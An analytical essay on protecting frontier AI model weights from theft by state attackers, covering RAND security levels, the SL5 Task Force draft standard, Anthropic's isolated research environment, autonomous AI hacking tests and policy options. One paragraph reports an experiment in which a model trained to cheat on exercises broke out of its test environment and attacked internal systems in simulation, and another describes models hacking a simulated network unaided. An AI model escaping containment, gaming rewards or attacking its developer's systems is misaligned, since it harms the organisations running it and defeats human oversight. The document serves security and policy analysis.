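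Most of the work that protects weights had started earlier. In April Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

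These are the right measures against theft. They also imply that at least some clusters still allowed outbound traffic by default almost a year after the ASL-3 standard took effect. Other controls could have protected the weights on those clusters, so this does not prove a breach of the standard. But it is a better guide to Anthropic's security in early 2026 than any of the published grades, and nobody outside the company could have known it at the time.

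The incidents also raise the possibility that a model could act as an insider. To test how severe this could become, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack Anthropic's internal systems and those of other organizations. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. No real system was at risk, and the model was trying to get high scores, not steal weights. Still, a developer that gives agents wide access to its network has to guard the weights against them as well as against its staff.

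Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a published set of practices. These include checking that the environment is sealed before each test and watching the model while it runs. Most of these testers only query the models, while the cloud companies hold the weights. Anthropic has published much less about what it requires of the cloud companies.

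## The feasibility and cost of keeping out a top state attacker

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It also thought that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would need investment well beyond what developers were on course to make.

Developers still seem to be a long way from SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that the best were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from outside the companies, but they fit Anthropic's admission in August that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop state attackers.

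SL4 is a more realistic goal than SL5. Its main controls exist in some form, and Thiergart thinks only SL5 requires industry and government to build the defenses together. China could get past SL4 only with its best effort, and even the top cyber powers can run just a handful of such operations a year. Chinese intelligence would therefore have to choose which American models to target. A model that can do AI research by itself would surely be worth an operation. For most other models, moving every leading developer to SL4 would probably protect more of the lead over the next two years than planning for SL5.

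### The SL5 Task Force

The most detailed work on the highest security level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 with about 40 members. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants from AI companies, chipmakers, data centers and government. By March 2026, the technical group alone had about 100 people. Contributors included OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

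*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of requirements, and it concentrates on preparations that take years. The group aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for companies to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 now.

That may be too late, because the draft is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and Anthropic thinks its own models could plausibly automate that research as soon as early 2027. On that estimate, the strongest protection would arrive one to two years after the models it is mainly meant to protect. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

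### Chips, buildings, staff and customers

In the draft, a developer's research network has no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights are kept in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run. Researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other protection still cannot extract the weights quickly enough for the theft to be useful.

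Chips may be the slowest part to change. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only internally, block the surrounding server from accessing their memory, run only signed code and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these features, but they rely partly on the server's main processor, and vendors don't promise that commercial products will withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Chipmakers have to include such features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to persuade its suppliers now.

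The supply chain is also a problem, because someone who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass all the other protections. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. Developers can inspect samples and buy from several suppliers, but a sample can miss a small number of altered parts. If a spy altered 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000, a developer who inspected 100 at random would have only about a 10% chance of picking any of them.

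The buildings would follow the rules for rooms in which the US government handles secret intelligence. They would need shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors, a ban on wireless devices, ideally no windows, and at least two authorized people present at all times. Each enclave would have to fit inside one building, and large transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several data centers, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. The draft would let some engineers work away from the data centers, in secure offices in places like San Francisco, but the group is also unsure whether anyone can protect long-distance links against a state.

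Staff are harder to secure than buildings, because money alone cannot buy good vetting. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the government's, people at the upper levels are also interviewed, and the company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. Any operation on the weights requires two people. But a private company cannot search intelligence files for an employee's contact with a foreign service, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may need the government's help here. The existing clearance system would not solve the problem, because Thiergart considers it too slow for the industry and many technical staff are not American citizens.

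Serving customers is the other difficulty. RAND's 2024 study noted that selling access to a model online limits how far a company can isolate it. Suppose a company caps outgoing data so that a terabyte of weights would take a year to leave. That allows about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 700 million tokens of text a day. A research group could probably work within that limit, especially if the model's long chains of reasoning stayed inside the enclave, as the draft suggests. But a service with 100 million daily users could send each of them only seven tokens a day, or about five words. The company could add enclaves, but each would hold another copy of the weights and give a thief who controlled several of them another way out.

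The draft avoids this problem by closing its network to customers and the rest of the public. Thiergart and colleagues chose this design because they expect the best models to create more value through internal research than through sales. SL5 would therefore protect a model only until its release. Suppose Chinese developers need seven months to match a new model, and its owner uses it internally for three months before selling access from ordinary commercial servers. A thief who has to wait for the release gains at most four months instead of seven. A longer period of internal use would protect more of the lead, but the company would lose revenue and the public would know less about what it had built.

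Algorithmic secrets are hard to protect with this design. The draft covers valuable research and software as well as weights, and developers that want to protect their methods may need buildings with stricter security. But RAND describes this knowledge as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, and most of that cannot be kept inside an enclave.

### Anthropic's isolated research environment

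In February 2026, Anthropic was considering a small-scale test of part of this approach, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its old targets. The "mock secure research environment" would be a miniature version of its normal work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic wanted to learn what such a setup would look like and how much it would slow people down.

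Anthropic chose the project in April and set a May 15 deadline for the first phase, a list of the necessary components with preliminary estimates of cost and time. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 so that it could put the resources into hardening its existing systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also says that by that month, early discussions had left the company skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

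The October update was more encouraging. Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had studied the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it needed and begun introducing them into its real systems. It also planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic had not focused on the physical controls because it prioritized other work. It considered the goal broadly achieved, which seems fair for the networks but generous for the project as first described. Physical security is the foundation of the SL5 draft, since someone who can walk up to a server may be able to get around network protections. Anthropic has since added goals for the physical security of its data centers, so it may close this gap through that work.

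The October update also does not settle the doubt from May. Isolating the machines that run a finished model is easier than isolating those used for research, because researchers constantly bring in new data and software. Anthropic has not made clear whether the isolated machines will serve customers, its own staff or both.

Anthropic built the prototypes largely to find out how much isolation reduces productivity, but its public update does not give a figure, which would be the most useful result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether isolation slows research by 5% or 50%, and the case for adopting it depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. Publishing the figure would help other developers and the government, and would be of almost no use to a thief.

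### AI as attacker and defender

Attackers are improving while developers prepare. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. On December 1, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far, without human help.

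| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |

Constantin (2026) gives these figures and describes how the institute made the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many good security practices and, unlike earlier ones, had no weakness planted for the models to find.

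The conditions still favored the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, though this matters little here because a state would use a model whose safeguards it could remove. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team matters a lot, because a developer would be looking for intruders, and many of its protections are meant to give it time to find them.

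Even so, the result is a problem for RAND's scale, which grades attackers by their money and staff. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than the $1,000 RAND allows an amateur, and the $10,000 budget of an SL2 attacker would cover about 60 runs. If skill becomes this cheap, security that stops a crime syndicate this year may not stop it next year, and a developer could drop to a lower security level even if its defenses stay the same.

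A top state attacker would probably gain less skill from a tool like GPT-6.2 Astra than weaker attackers would, because it already employs hundreds of experts, but it could run many more operations at once. Chinese intelligence may soon have a similar tool. If Chinese developers caught up with GPT-6.2 Astra as quickly as Zhipu caught up with Mythos Preview, their equivalent would appear around spring 2027.

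Until then, American developers have the better tool and can use it to test their own defenses. At $168 a run, a developer could attack a copy of its own network every day for about $61,000 a year and repair the weaknesses before anyone else finds them. The repairs would cost far more than the tests, and some would take months. The tests also wouldn't reveal an employee working for China or an altered chip.

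AI also does little to speed up the extraction of the weights if hardware limits how fast data can leave, no matter how quickly a model breaks in. For now, AI probably favors the attacker, since developers still rely on ordinary networks that they cannot repair quickly. The advantage could shift to a developer that isolates its weights, caps the outflow in hardware and tests its defenses with the newest models before anyone else has them.

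### What the security costs in time

Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next main training run by at least six weeks gives a first idea of the cost. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei did not say how much of the delay was for securing the weights and how much was for alignment.

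Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, while the two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model are about 1% of it. Under the break-even rule, if a theft would erase the whole lead, losing two and a half days to new security is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by a little over one percentage point, while losing six weeks would require a cut of about 20 points.

The real cost might be even lower if Anthropic had already finished training one set of models and would now have used its chips for later stages of their training anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised this possibility, and nobody outside the company can rule it out.

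The delay is a poor measure of the burden of SL4 or SL5, though, because it happens only once, while stricter security would slow Anthropic's researchers every day. A lasting slowdown of 1% would take more than three and a half days a year, which is more than the modeled effect of the delay. Thiergart warned in 2025 that AI companies would lose a prohibitive amount of productivity if they divided up information as strictly as secret government programs do.

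Another of Anthropic's new precautions makes security more urgent. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, far more than the training delay does. The finished weights would be on the company's servers during that longer wait, so a Chinese developer that stole them on the first day could use the model for research two to three months before its owner did.

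### Paying for security together

Competition at home is the obstacle a company feels most directly. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and accepts a 10% slowdown for better security. Over a year it gives up 1.2 months, more than half of its advantage. If every American developer accepted the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others. A company that acted alone would also do little to protect the national lead, since China could steal from its competitors instead.

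According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. That liability could encourage a company to guard a model that criminals might use as a weapon. But it gives the company little reason to guard against a theft that only helps China catch up, because no particular victim would have an obvious claim.

*AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda from July 2026, draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It argues that states pose threats no single company can address, and recommends public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. The experts' top ten priorities include confidential computing, tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, and public-private partnerships. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI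 developers, and they acknowledge that it could profit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for this conflict of interest.

The top priority on the security experts' list is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Deterrence does not depend on keeping every attacker out, and it might not reduce researchers' productivity at all. But the United States can punish only thefts that it detects and traces, so deterrence requires good monitoring inside the companies. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranks second and is also among the six most cost-effective measures.

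The government has several things that a developer cannot easily buy.

| Problem | What a developer can do alone | What the government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Request security features and inspect samples | Access to its program of trusted chip suppliers |
| Buildings | Build secure rooms and certify them itself | Independent accreditation, or a shared facility |
| Staff | Use forms, interviews and monitoring | Intelligence checks and clearer legal authority |
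| Links between sites | Combine commercial encryption devices from two makers | Stronger devices approved by the NSA |
| Attacks in progress | Watch its own network | Classified warnings about what foreign services are attempting |

Intelligence sharing would be the quickest to start, because it needs no new buildings or chips. It would also help developers decide where to spend, since a developer that knows which suppliers or employees China is targeting can protect those first. A shared facility would take longer, but several companies could use it for their most valuable models without each paying for its own. Independent accreditation would also help, since Thiergart and colleagues question whether a company's certification of its own rooms means much.

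Sella Nevo of RAND wants a national sprint to reach SL5, as proposed in the Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Such rewards seem well suited to AI developers, which need power and new data centers. A company that got its next data center running several months earlier might regain more time than it had lost to the security work.

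No current official text requires developers to meet such a level. A common standard would address domestic competition most directly, because a company could no longer gain on its American competitors by spending less on security. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block only releases. In November, he proposed letting it block training and internal use too, including for models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in security. This comes close to an industry-wide rule that developers must stop if their security falls behind, and his own company says it cannot commit to SL4 on its own. Lifland agrees that the government should have this authority, but thinks that limiting the computing power used for AI research is a better way to slow development.

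A stop rule would have to start at a security level that developers can reach. SL4 is a reasonable first requirement for models used to automate AI research, and the government could raise it to SL5 once the chips, buildings and vetting exist. Until then, China's best operation might still succeed against a company that follows every rule.
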